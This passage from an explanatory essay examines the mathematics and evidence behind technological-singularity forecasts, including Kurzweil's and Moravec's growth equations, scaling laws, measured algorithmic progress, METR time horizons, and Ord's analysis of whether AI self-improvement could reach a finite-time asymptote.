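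The n ln n rule is the most plausible of the three, but it depends on the assumption about how quickly the value of contacts falls off. All three rules measure a network's value to its users, not its intelligence. For example, a nationwide telephone network is extremely valuable but isn't considered intelligent.

### The network term in Kurzweil's equation

Kurzweil had already chosen n log n in 2005. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he called Metcalfe's estimate overstated because the Internet becomes more valuable to him when it doubles in size, but not twice as valuable. He then used the rule in an equation for W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers:

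dW/dt = W + W ln W

The first term on the right gives ordinary exponential growth. The second adds a network effect, in which each piece of knowledge is assumed to become more useful as the number of other pieces grows.

Kurzweil prints the solution as W = exp(e^t), but this solves the equation only if one leaves out the first term. To solve the full equation, let y = ln W. The growth rate of y is the growth rate of W divided by W, so

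dy/dt = 1 + y

If W starts at 1, then y starts at 0, and the solution is y = e^t − 1. Therefore

W = exp(e^t − 1)

The slip does not weaken his argument, since both solutions are double exponentials. W reaches 5.6 at t = 1, about 600 at t = 2 and almost 200 million at t = 3.

The choice of network rule matters much more. If Kurzweil had used Metcalfe's rule on its own, the equation would have been dW/dt = W², and W, starting from 1, would become infinite at t = 1. With Reed's rule, dW/dt = 2^W, W would become infinite at about t = 0.72. Whether knowledge reaches infinity in a finite time in this model therefore depends on a judgement about how much people value their less important contacts.

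The argument also depends on substituting knowledge for the number of users in n log n. The case for n log n concerns people, and Kurzweil gives no evidence that facts about chip design gain value from one another in the same way. If n is the number of people, the network effect multiplies the growth rate of knowledge by roughly ln n. Going from one billion users to eight billion raises ln n from 20.7 to 22.8, or by 10%. Once everyone is online, ln n stops rising and the equation gives ordinary exponential growth again.

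### The ceiling on users

Coffman and Odlyzko saw in 1998 that the number of Internet users could not grow 100-fold in the next decade, because it would exceed the world's population. User growth had to follow an S-curve. If the number of users had doubled every year from 100 million in late 1997, it would have reached a billion by early 2001. Experts cited by the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed for a slowdown and correctly predicted a billion by 2005.

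The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, estimated that about 6 billion people used the Internet in 2025, roughly three-quarters of the world's population. The number of users took five years to double from one billion to two billion, and about nine more to reach four billion. It cannot double again from 6 billion with today's population. Even if the remaining 2.2 billion people all came online, the value of the network would rise by only about 39% under the n ln n rule and 87% under Metcalfe's.

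Traffic has no such obvious ceiling, because each person can send and receive more. Coffman and Odlyzko therefore saw no reason to expect a slowdown in the next decade. They had corrected a wildly exaggerated growth rate, but their own extrapolation turned out too high as well:

| Period | Growth in traffic per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1994, US backbones | about 100% | 1 year |
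| 1995–1996, US backbones | about 10-fold | 110 days |
| 1997–2000, US backbones | about 100% | 1 year |
| 2008, Odlyzko's estimate | 50–60% | 1.5 to 1.7 years |
| 2015–2020, Cisco's forecast | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 2025, Cloudflare's network | about 19% | 4 years |

These figures cover different networks, and some are uncertain. CircleID's *How Fast is Internet Traffic Growing?* objected to the 2008 estimate because Odlyzko used only public data, while more and more traffic was moving to private exchanges. Another firm with some private data put growth between 50% and 100%. The rate for 2015 to 2020 is a forecast from *The Zettabyte Era* (2016) by the equipment maker Cisco, and the latest rate comes from one company that delivers web pages for many sites. Even so, the figures clearly show growth slowing. Odlyzko wrote in *The Growth Rate and the Nature of Internet Traffic* (2017) that the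 growth rate was "continuing its long decline", despite huge potential sources of new demand.

Traffic is still growing exponentially, but much more slowly than before. Traffic volume is also a poor measure of how much thinking a network supports, because pictures use far more bandwidth than text, and video uses more still. A person who switches from reading an article to watching a video of someone reading it aloud may generate a thousand times the traffic without learning anything more.

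### What networks contributed to AI

The archives have probably mattered most of the four quantities that Vinge saw rising together. People put enormous amounts of text on the web for one another to read, and AI developers later used it to train language models. About 60% of the training text for OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, came from a filtered copy of the web, and another 22% came from pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to. Without the web, somebody would have had to collect and digitise a comparable amount of writing first.

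Kurzweil came close to forecasting that a network would become intelligent. In 2001 he expected computers to understand what they read by the second decade of the century, then to read all the world's literature, and ultimately to gather knowledge by "venturing out on the web". But he presented this as a way to supply software for artificial minds, not as the network becoming intelligent.

Vinge's forecast fits less well. The people whose writing trains a language model take no part in its thinking, and the model runs on computers that belong to one company. Language models are therefore much closer to his route through AI than to an Internet that wakes up together with its users. One could still say that a model distils the "group mind" he admired on USENET, since it learns from what millions of people wrote. The supply of that text depends on how much people write. Epoch AI estimated in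 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032 if they kept increasing their training data at the same pace.

Very fast networks within and between data centres also let many chips work as one machine. Vinge admired the Internet's "anarchy" as evidence of its potential, whereas a single company plans these networks for a single purpose. Counting these networks as a second trend alongside computing also makes little sense, because figures for AI supercomputers already include the combined machine's computing power.

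## Whether faster hardware produces intelligence

Forecasters who rely on hardware trends assume that somebody will find programs that turn fast calculation into thought. Kurzweil expected scientists' understanding of the brain to grow exponentially and to lead to the software by the time the hardware was ready. AI Impacts identified the growth of this understanding as a key disagreement between him and his critics. In the 1990s nobody could plot progress in AI software as Moravec had plotted computer speeds, so both sides relied heavily on thought experiments.

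### Fast dogs and fast insects

Vinge himself raised one of the best-known objections when he doubted that speed alone could give a dog's mind a human insight. The AI researcher Toby Walsh turned this into an argument against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (Walsh, 2016), writing that a faster dog is still unlikely to play chess. Human intelligence also depends on many years of experience and training, which Walsh doubted a faster processor could replace. He still expected superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years, but thought they might arrive without runaway growth, with people programming much of their intelligence by hand.

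Alexander Chislenko, another participant in Hanson's 1998 debate, made a similar argument. He said that if programmers can model a small insect's intelligence today, and computers have a million times the speed and memory in 40 years, the result will only be a lot of very fast insects. A millionfold improvement in 40 years means doubling every two years, so Chislenko was granting Vinge a hardware trend close to Moore's law. He thought that qualitative progress would need better design methods, which slow humans would have to invent or computers would have to evolve automatically. He considered evolution promising, but too slow for designing a spacecraft's control system, for example, and too risky for a nuclear power station.

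Chislenko also remarked that people always pay most attention to whichever quantity is about to peak. Vinge replied that hardware deserves special attention because it has a plausible connection with superhuman intelligence. This reply doesn't address Chislenko's insect example, which casts doubt on that connection.

Both examples are convincing as long as the program stays the same. A chess program from 1990 would play the same kind of chess on a modern computer, only faster or a few moves deeper. But a program that learns from data can use extra computing to become a different program. Vinge allowed for this in 1993 when he added that a "cleverly rewired" dog mind might do better at high speed.

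In his 1998 replies, Vinge also wrote that if engineers went on building large systems out of deterministic software, he would bet that they would fail because of the complexity. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods, the singularity was likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems as if they were animals. In 2012, a neural network called AlexNet won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, loosely modelled on the connections between nerve cells. Training adjusts the numbers until the network gets most of its examples right, so nobody has to write rules for recognising a cat. This is much closer to Chislenko's automatic evolution than to design by slow humans, and it is the main reason the dog and the insects are not good guides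 to what faster hardware can do.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011, a year before AlexNet, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published an essay against Kurzweil's date of 2045. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out their reasoning. Human-level AI needs software, and there are three ways to get it:

- **Understand the brain in detail.** Allen and Greaves thought neuroscience had barely begun to do this and was not accelerating exponentially.
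- **Copy a brain.** A scan shows how the parts connect, but researchers would still have to know how each part behaves, so this route leads back to the first.
- **Build something equivalent from scratch.** AI research seemed very far from this and was also not improving exponentially.

They argued that a "complexity brake" slows all this work, because as scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and their theories become more complicated. In a passage that *Existential risk from AI* reprints, they concluded that nobody could create the necessary software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

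Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes his main counterarguments, including that the brain is less complicated than it looks. A design that specified every connection separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, but by Kurzweil's estimate the genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information. He inferred that the brain must repeat the same patterns many times, and thought the cortex contained about a billion similar pattern recognisers. He conceded that experience adds far more information, but said AI systems can learn from experience too.

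Kurzweil's calculation puts an upper limit on the length of the brain's design, but a short design can still be hard to discover, just as a one-page proof can take mathematicians centuries to find. He also made a better reply, pointing out that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs the same functions.

Language models have since provided stronger evidence for the same point. GPT-3 has 175 billion adjustable numbers, and its developers chose none of them by hand. The program that trains such a model is short by comparison, much as Kurzweil said the genome is short compared with a description of the brain. GPT-3's developers did not need a theory of cognition, and they still can't explain in detail how the model produces most of its answers. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that useful general-purpose software has to wait for a science of the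 mind. They may still be right that neuroscience advances slowly, but progress in AI depends on it much less than they argued.

AI Impacts had also pointed out that Allen and Greaves offered no measurements of how fast the field was progressing or how far it had to go. Without those measurements, slow progress and a long way to go do not show that the field will miss a particular date.

### Scaling laws

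A language model learns by guessing the next word of a text, over and over again. Its error, which researchers call the loss, is high when it gave the actual next word a low probability. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI reported that this error falls along a smooth curve as developers increase the size of the model, the amount of text and the computing they use for training. Curves of this kind are called scaling laws. Researchers at DeepMind fitted one in 2022 with the form

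L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the error, N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model, and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. E is the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from experiments, and α and β are both roughly a third.

The computing needed for training is proportional to the model's size, N, times the amount of training text, D. Making both eight times as large therefore takes 64 times as much computing. The two shrinking terms fall roughly with the cube roots of N and D, so this halves them both. Developers therefore need about 64 times as much computing to halve the error they can remove.

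Six doublings of computing take nine years if the budget is fixed and the price of computing halves every 18 months. They take three years or less if computing grows four- to fivefold a year, as it has in the largest training runs.

Developers can now measure how much a model improves when they use more computing, which is the best evidence so far for the step from hardware to intelligence. Moravec could only assume that enough operations per second would make intelligent programs possible. Some of the ideas behind neural networks were decades old by 2012 but had needed more computing to work well. Walsh himself quotes the neural-network pioneer Yann LeCun as saying that earlier networks had set no records in continuous speech recognition because "they were not big enough".

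Walsh was right that intelligence needs experience, but faster hardware has let machines gain more of it by training on more text. GPT-3 processed about 300 billion words and word fragments in training. A person reading eight hours a day would need roughly 5,000 years to read that much. The dog in Vinge's example is a poor model of a machine that trains on new text, because the dog has a thousand years to think but learns nothing new from the world.

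Scaling laws are far from sufficient for forecasting. They predict a model's average error over a large body of text, and nobody can calculate from this number whether the model will be able to run a company or discover a drug. The predicted improvements also require more text, not just more computing. The eightfold increase in training text over three years amounts to doubling it every year, which would soon use up what people have written.

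Walsh also argues, correctly, that exponential growth in hardware won't make every problem easy. For some problems, the work doubles with each added item, so a computer a million times as fast can handle only 20 more items in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Good approximations often help, as Walsh admits, but some problems are hard even to approximate. People face the same limits, however, so this is no reason to think that machines can't overtake them.

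### How much of the progress came from hardware

Yudkowsky later summed up the trouble with Moravec's method in an imagined conversation between the two of them, set in 1988. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on three factors:

1. how much computing power is available at each date,
2. how much researchers know about algorithms and cognition at each date, and
3. how much computing power it takes to build human-level AI, given what they know.

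Only the first can be graphed as a steady trend. The second is hard to quantify, and people know almost nothing about the third. Yudkowsky compared this with his own joke that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the joke were exactly true, nobody could use it to predict when the world will end, because nobody knows today's minimum.

Researchers have since begun to measure part of the second factor by estimating how much less computing is needed each year to match an earlier system's performance. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* collects several of these estimates. The computing needed to match AlexNet at recognising images fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. For language models, one group estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to a later critique, this could be about ten times too high,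 because the systems that looked most efficient also tended to use more computing. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated faster progress in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with efficiency rising four- or fivefold each year, depending on which of two families of Meta models they used in the calculation.

| Systems | Gain per year | Computing needed halves every |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | 15 months |
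| Language models, 2012–2023 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| The same, if ten times too high | 2-fold | 12 months |
| Language models, from benchmark scores | 4- to 5-fold | 5 to 6 months |

Over ten years, a gain of 1.7-fold a year compounds to about 200-fold, and a gain of fourfold a year to about a million-fold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives two reasons for caution about any single figure. Several improvements used together can achieve less than the product of their separate effects, and the measured rate depends on which older algorithm serves as the starting point. Its experiments also compare older network designs with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to test whether the transformer's advantage depends on scale. If a design helps more on large computers, part of the apparent gain from software requires better hardware, and no one can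 cleanly separate the contributions of the two.

Even the lowest of these rates makes a large difference to forecasts like Moravec's. If hardware performance doubles every 18 months and algorithms stay the same, a millionfold shortfall takes 30 years to close. If better algorithms also halve the computing required every 15 months, it takes about 14 years, and if they halve it every six months, seven and a half. A forecast that ignores software could therefore be decades out even if it is right about the brain's computing power and the hardware trend.

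By a rough calculation, little of the recent progress came from cheaper computing. If the computing used for the largest training runs grows 4.5-fold a year and better algorithms add a 2.5-fold gain, the combined increase is about 11-fold a year. AI chips' performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year, which accounts for roughly a sixth of this growth on a logarithmic scale. Better algorithms account for almost two-fifths, and larger budgets and longer training runs account for the rest, nearly half. These shares are approximate because the underlying figures cover different years and different sets of machines, but cheaper computing would remain the smallest of the three under any of the estimates in the table.

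Vinge and Moravec correctly predicted that more computing would bring more capable machines, but they were wrong about where most of that computing would come from. Moravec based his dates on a machine that cost about 1,000 dollars, whereas companies now spend billions on the machines that train their models. They can afford this because they can run many copies of a trained model and spread the cost of training across millions of users.

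### Measuring capability directly

Instead of estimating Yudkowsky's three factors, a forecaster can plot what AI systems are able to do. The most general attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses the method of Ho and colleagues. No single test works for long, because weak models all score close to zero on a hard test and strong ones all score close to 100% on an easy one. The method therefore combines many tests by assuming that

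score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α depends on how much the test's questions vary in difficulty. The function σ is an S-curve that runs from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests and looked for the capabilities and difficulties that best fit these scores.

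They found that the capability of the best models had risen by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. A gain of 0.55 units is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The rise was nearly linear, although the method doesn't use models' release dates or the amount of computing they used.

The published index, which uses larger units, rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, by Epoch AI's figures. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) put OpenAI's newest model at 167, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. April 2024 is within months of the first models that developers trained to reason at length before answering, a change in method as well as in scale.

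METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more concrete measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. The tasks are mostly in programming and related technical work. Most of the following values come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026).

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
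|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

METR calculated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 it corrected its model, which lowered its estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that the horizon at which models succeed 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

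In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the value for Claude Mythos Preview is only a lower bound. It also described its June figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. METR's data therefore can't show whether the horizon has kept doubling at the same pace since the spring of 2026. Even a model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person two working days, and its results on well-defined technical problems may not carry over to work in which people disagree about what counts as success.

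The two measures describe much the same progress, yet the index rises in a straight line while the time horizon grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that the formula

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

converts one into the other fairly well. It gives just under 4 minutes for GPT-4 and about 180 for GPT-5. A gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so it doubles about every four months.

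Walsh had warned that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends entirely on the scale used to measure it. The same ambiguity affects Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", the idea that the effectiveness of software grows only as the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. This looks roughly true on the index, where capability has risen steadily while computing has grown exponentially, but false on the time horizon. Vinge admitted that his statement was "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. The practical worry behind it was that large software systems would collapse under their own complexity, and progress on either scale is evidence against such a collapse.

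A single number also hides differences between models. Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that involves images. Some of the gains may reflect preparation for the tests. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped treating SWE-bench Verified as a good measure of coding ability, partly because its audit found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

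Neither measure supplies Yudkowsky's third factor. Ho and colleagues set the zero point of their scale at the difficulty of one of the tests, and they could move it without changing how well the model fits. No point on the scale marks human intelligence. They extrapolated their trend to October 2028 and got an increase three times as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. But they acknowledged that people have only vague intuitions about what such increases mean, so it is hard to say which tasks the resulting systems could perform.

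## The asymptote argument and its mathematics

Moravec and Kurzweil had to estimate the power of a human brain before they could name a date, and newer measures of AI capability also have no point that marks human intelligence. A curve with a vertical asymptote seems to avoid this problem, because the asymptote itself gives a date. The asymptote argument derives such a curve from Moore's law by assuming that computers will design computers, so that each doubling of their speed also makes the designers twice as fast.

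### Two years, one year, six months

Yudkowsky published the best-known version in early 1996, in an essay called *Staring into the Singularity*. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter quotes its central passage: Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, calls it the most compelling argument for a singularity. It runs as follows:

1. While people do the research, computer speed doubles every two years. A doubling therefore takes two years of work.
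2. Computers that match human researchers take over. They still need two years of work for the next doubling, and because they think at human speed, two calendar years pass.
3. The new computers think twice as fast, so they finish the next two years of work in one year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

The total time is

2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so infinitely many fit within the four years. The machines would not experience this as hurried, since each doubling would still take them two years of thought. Hutter points out that Moore's law would then imply its own breakdown, through an enormous acceleration rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

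The steps are a simplification, because designers could start using an improvement before a doubling is complete. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) works out the smooth version, in which the growth rate rises continuously with the machines' ability. With an 18-month doubling time, ability becomes infinite in this model 2.16 years after machines match human engineers, compared with three years if they improve in steps.

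Both versions count the time to the asymptote from the point when machines match human researchers, so the argument still needs a threshold. Kendiukhov's example assumes that the brain is 100 times as powerful as the best computers. Ordinary exponential growth takes ten years to close that gap, and the last 2.16 years begin only after that. If the gap were ten times larger, the asymptote would come about five years later, just as in Moravec's forecasts.

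### Solomonoff's infinity point

In a December post to the Extropians mailing list, *Whose fault are the infinities?*, Yudkowsky (1999) asked whether he had been the first to suggest that machine self-improvement might actually go to infinity. Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of learning from data, had suggested this earlier, in a model with an "infinity point" published eleven years before Yudkowsky's essay.

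Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered more researchers instead of faster ones. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and R the amount spent each year on machines that do research. Then

dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

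The community grows by whatever the year's budget buys, and the price of computing falls at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halves the price every four years, which makes A equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. When there are as many machine researchers as human ones, the price halves in two years. Combining the equations gives

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

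The c² term makes the community infinite at a finite date for any positive budget. This takes about four and a half years if R is 1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. It takes about 11 years if R is 0.1 and about 21 if R is 0.01. Cutting the budget by a factor of 100 makes the wait less than five times as long.

In 1985, Solomonoff estimated that hardware with the power of one human brain would cost ten million dollars. Ten thousand such machines, his generous estimate for matching the computer science community, would have cost 100 billion dollars. If that cost halved every four years, it would fall to 100 million dollars after forty years. Spending ten million dollars a year from then on makes R equal to 0.1 and puts the infinity point around 2036, provided that someone has meanwhile worked out how to make the machines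 think. Solomonoff was much less sure about this condition and thought a general theory of problem solving might take anywhere from one to fifty years.

He didn't believe the predicted infinity would occur. When an infinity appears in science, he wrote, the equations usually stop being valid as they approach it, and he thought the weak point here was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. For technologies that nobody had discovered yet, he admitted, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past." But he thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold within the 11 years. Such a community might produce a century's worth of science in a year, which he compared to presenting relativity, cars, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers to the public all at once.

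In the model, almost all of this growth comes at the end. The community reaches ten times its original size about 14 months before the infinity point, and a hundred times about six weeks before it. A forecast of hundredfold growth is therefore reliable only if the equations stay accurate until very near the point where Solomonoff expected them to fail.

### What Hanson and Yudkowsky disputed

Yudkowsky posted his version to the Extropians list in November 1996. He claimed that no task could hold the machines back, however steeply its difficulty grew, and that a "recursive Moore's Law" was enough even if they never became smarter. Hanson (1996) replied in two lines that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky would need a more detailed argument to show that it doubles every two subjective years.

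The remark about smartness weakens the argument only a little, because the argument concerns speed alone and only requires machines that match human chip designers at the start. Hanson's other objection is much more serious. The two-year doubling time describes the pace of human engineers at a particular stage of the technology. Moore's law does not imply that the hundredth doubling would take as much thought as the tenth, or that the work consists entirely of thinking.

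Two years later, Yudkowsky conceded most of this. In a September 1998 post, *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, he said he had meant the scenario to illustrate positive feedback and that it "does not describe a plausible situation". He acknowledged that nothing justified continuing a fixed doubling time for ever, or assuming that machines would have exactly the abilities and doubling time of human researchers. He still called the scenario a pessimistic projection, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed.

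Yudkowsky kept the scenario as what he called a least-case argument. Like Hanson, he assumed that most people would accept an unrecognizable world in a billion years and objected only to the speed. He argued that if machines can fit a billion years of thought into a short time, the pace of human history is no longer a guide. This is a reasonable reply to someone who finds rapid change absurd in principle, but it doesn't answer Hanson, who wanted to know why the machines would keep getting faster. In the same post, Yudkowsky estimated that a singularity would follow between an hour and a year after the first machine of superhuman technological ability, but he gave no calculation for either figure.

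### Moravec's equations

In February 1999, Moravec tried to derive the acceleration from assumptions about knowledge. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, uses W for the world's knowledge and V for the speed of computers, in units that remove all constants. He assumes that every fixed addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

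If a constant number of people add knowledge (W) at a steady pace, then dW/dt = 1 and computer speed (V) follows V = exp(t), an ordinary Moore's law. If computers do all the research and add knowledge in proportion to their speed, then dW/dt = V and V = −1/t, a hyperbola that becomes infinite at t = 0. Earlier dates have negative values of t.

Moravec thought it most realistic that people keep working while computers gradually overtake them, so he added the two contributions:

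dW/dt = 1 + V

To solve this, let u = 1/V = exp(−W). Then du/dt = −u(1 + V) = −(u + 1), so u + 1 shrinks exponentially. Setting the date of the asymptote to t = 0 gives u = exp(−t) − 1, and therefore

V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1)

Long before t = 0, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and V is almost exactly exp(t), the old Moore's law. Computers contribute as much as people when V = 1, which happens at t = −ln 2. The doubling time of the old exponential is also ln 2, so one original doubling period then remains before t = 0. The table assumes an original doubling time of two years.

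| Computers' contribution to research, compared with people's | Increase in the growth rate | Time left before the asymptote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 13 years |
| 10% | 10% | 7 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3 years |
| 100% | 2-fold | 2 years |
| 10 times | 11-fold | 3 months |
| 100 times | 101-fold | 10 days |

Thirteen years before the asymptote, the doubling time has fallen only from 24 months to 23.8. Nobody could detect so small a change in the price of computing, whose measured halving time has varied between less than one year and more than three since the Second World War. With seven years left, the doubling time is still almost 22 months. If Moravec's equations were right, a steady trend in hardware would be no evidence that the asymptote is far away. The share of research that computers do would be a much better warning sign.

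Engineers have long used each generation of computers to design the next, so some feedback existed well before any machine could replace a researcher. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky asked how much more slowly Intel's engineers would develop chips if they had only computers from 1998, and how much faster they would work with sealed machines from 2018. He had no exact answer, but he thought it would be badly wrong to expect progress to drop back to its 1998 level. If human thinking sets the pace and computers only assist, decades of steady progress are not evidence for or against an acceleration once research no longer depends on people.

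Moravec called V = exp(W) "surely too optimistic". The formula is correct if inventions multiply one another's effects, as Kurzweil also argued. But new knowledge also makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through more of it takes more computing. He therefore tried weaker assumptions and found that the asymptote was surprisingly hard to remove. It remained with V = exp(√W) and even with V = W². Growth became exponential only when he reduced the relation to V = W.

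These weaker versions have a problem that Moravec doesn't discuss. If people alone add knowledge at a constant pace, V = W² makes computer speed grow only with the square of time, and V = W makes it grow linearly. Neither fits Moore's law. They can explain the historical trend only if human effort hasn't been constant, and it hasn't, because chipmakers have needed more and more researchers to sustain Moore's law. The historical record therefore can't establish V = exp(W), the version from which the asymptote follows most easily.

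### How fast the doubling times must shrink

Hanson's demand for a more detailed argument comes down to how much harder each doubling is than the last. Suppose it takes r times as much research. The researchers are also twice as fast each time, so every doubling takes r/2 times as long as the previous one. If the first takes two years, the total is

2 + 2(r/2) + 2(r/2)² + … = 2/(1 − r/2) years

as long as r is below 2. Yudkowsky's scenario is the case r = 1, in which research never gets harder.

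| r | First four doublings, in years | Time until the asymptote | Equivalent exponent a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 4 years | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1, 0.8 | 8 years | 1.42 |
| 1.8 | 2, 1.8, 1.6, 1.5 | 20 years | 1.15 |
| 2 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | none | 1 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.8 | none | 0.42 |

At r = 2, the extra difficulty exactly cancels the extra speed, and growth continues as an ordinary exponential even though machines do all the research. Above 2, progress slows.

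The last column translates r into the equation dW/dt = W^a, which is Sandberg's model with different letters. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−a) times as long as the one before, so a = 2 − log₂ r. As in Sandberg's version, the quantity reaches infinity only if a is greater than 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, shows what happens near the boundary by writing the exponent as (n + 1)/n. Starting from 1, the solution is

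x = (n/(n − t))ⁿ

which becomes infinite at t = n, so the asymptote recedes without limit as the exponent approaches 1.

Recent economic models split the difficulty into two effects. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord reviews these models in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026). He starts with a standard equation for the growth of technology, in which the rate of progress is proportional to L^λ · A^(1−β), where A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work, and β is above 0 if people find the easy ideas first. When AI systems do the research and A measures how efficiently they run, greater efficiency lets the same hardware run more researchers, so L is proportional to A. The rate of progress is then proportional to A^(1+λ−β), and the asymptote requires λ to be greater than β. Forethought's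 *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* treats the question in much the same way, as one of whether the feedback loop outweighs diminishing returns.

The power law itself is an assumption, though. For a general equation dA/dt = f(A), the time needed to gain a small amount dA is dA/f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

t* = ∫ dA/f(A)

taken from the starting level upwards. Growth has an asymptote if this integral is finite. For f(A) = A², starting from 1, it equals 1. For f(A) = A · ln A it is infinite, even though growth is faster than any exponential, and this is essentially the network term that led Kurzweil to double-exponential growth. Squaring the logarithm makes the integral finite again. The boundary is so fine that Ord doubts whether rough measurements of AI progress could ever show which side of it the world is on.

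He also points out that the integral depends on f at every level up to infinity, while researchers can only measure f over the range that AI has already covered. Whether returns have been diminishing or increasing so far therefore can't settle whether there is an asymptote. For example, if some measure of ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the pattern continues, the measure grows roughly as exp(0.05t²), where t is in months. Its growth rate keeps rising, but the measure is finite at every date.

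### The time it takes to go around the loop

All these differential equations assume that an improvement speeds up research the moment it occurs. In practice, researchers have to finish a chip or train a model before they can use it. Ord calls the time for one cycle of improvement the generation time, and he argues that it matters more for an asymptote than the size of each improvement does.

Under the equation dA/dt = A², A grows from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If A instead grows in generations that each last one unit and add A² to the current level, it only reaches 2 in that time, then rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. This growth is extremely fast but stays finite, because any finite period contains a finite number of generations and each adds a finite amount. If generation time has a lower limit above zero, no finite improvement per generation, however large,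 can produce an asymptote.

Ord's theorem is that ability reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if the generation times have a finite sum and ability grows without limit over the generations. Generation times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have a finite sum, so ability reaches infinity even if each generation adds only the same fixed amount. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on don't meet the first condition, because their sum is infinite.

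Shrinking doubling times are therefore weaker evidence of an asymptote than they appear. In the example with fixed generations, the doubling time falls towards zero and there is still no asymptote. Yudkowsky's scenario has one because the machines' thinking takes up the whole of each generation, so doubling their speed halves the generation time. If part of each generation doesn't speed up, there is no asymptote. Suppose that 18 months of the original two years are thinking and six months are manufacturing, which always takes the same time. Successive doublings take 24, 15, 10.5 and 8.3 months, and approach six months. Computers still become a thousand times as fast in about eight years instead of twenty, but growth settles into a new exponential.

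Ord thinks a floor of this kind is very likely. His examples of loops range in length from decades (replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips) to months (improving how developers train a model) to seconds (revising the software around a model). The fastest loops cover only a small part of what makes an AI system better, so he expects them to run out of improvements unless the slower loops advance too.

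He sketches a plausible course of events from this. Growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as machines take over and shorten the generation time. It then settles into a much faster but steady exponential rate until ability approaches a ceiling. Only the period of acceleration would resemble the asymptote argument, and extrapolating from it would wrongly predict infinite ability.

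### Why computing power cannot become infinite

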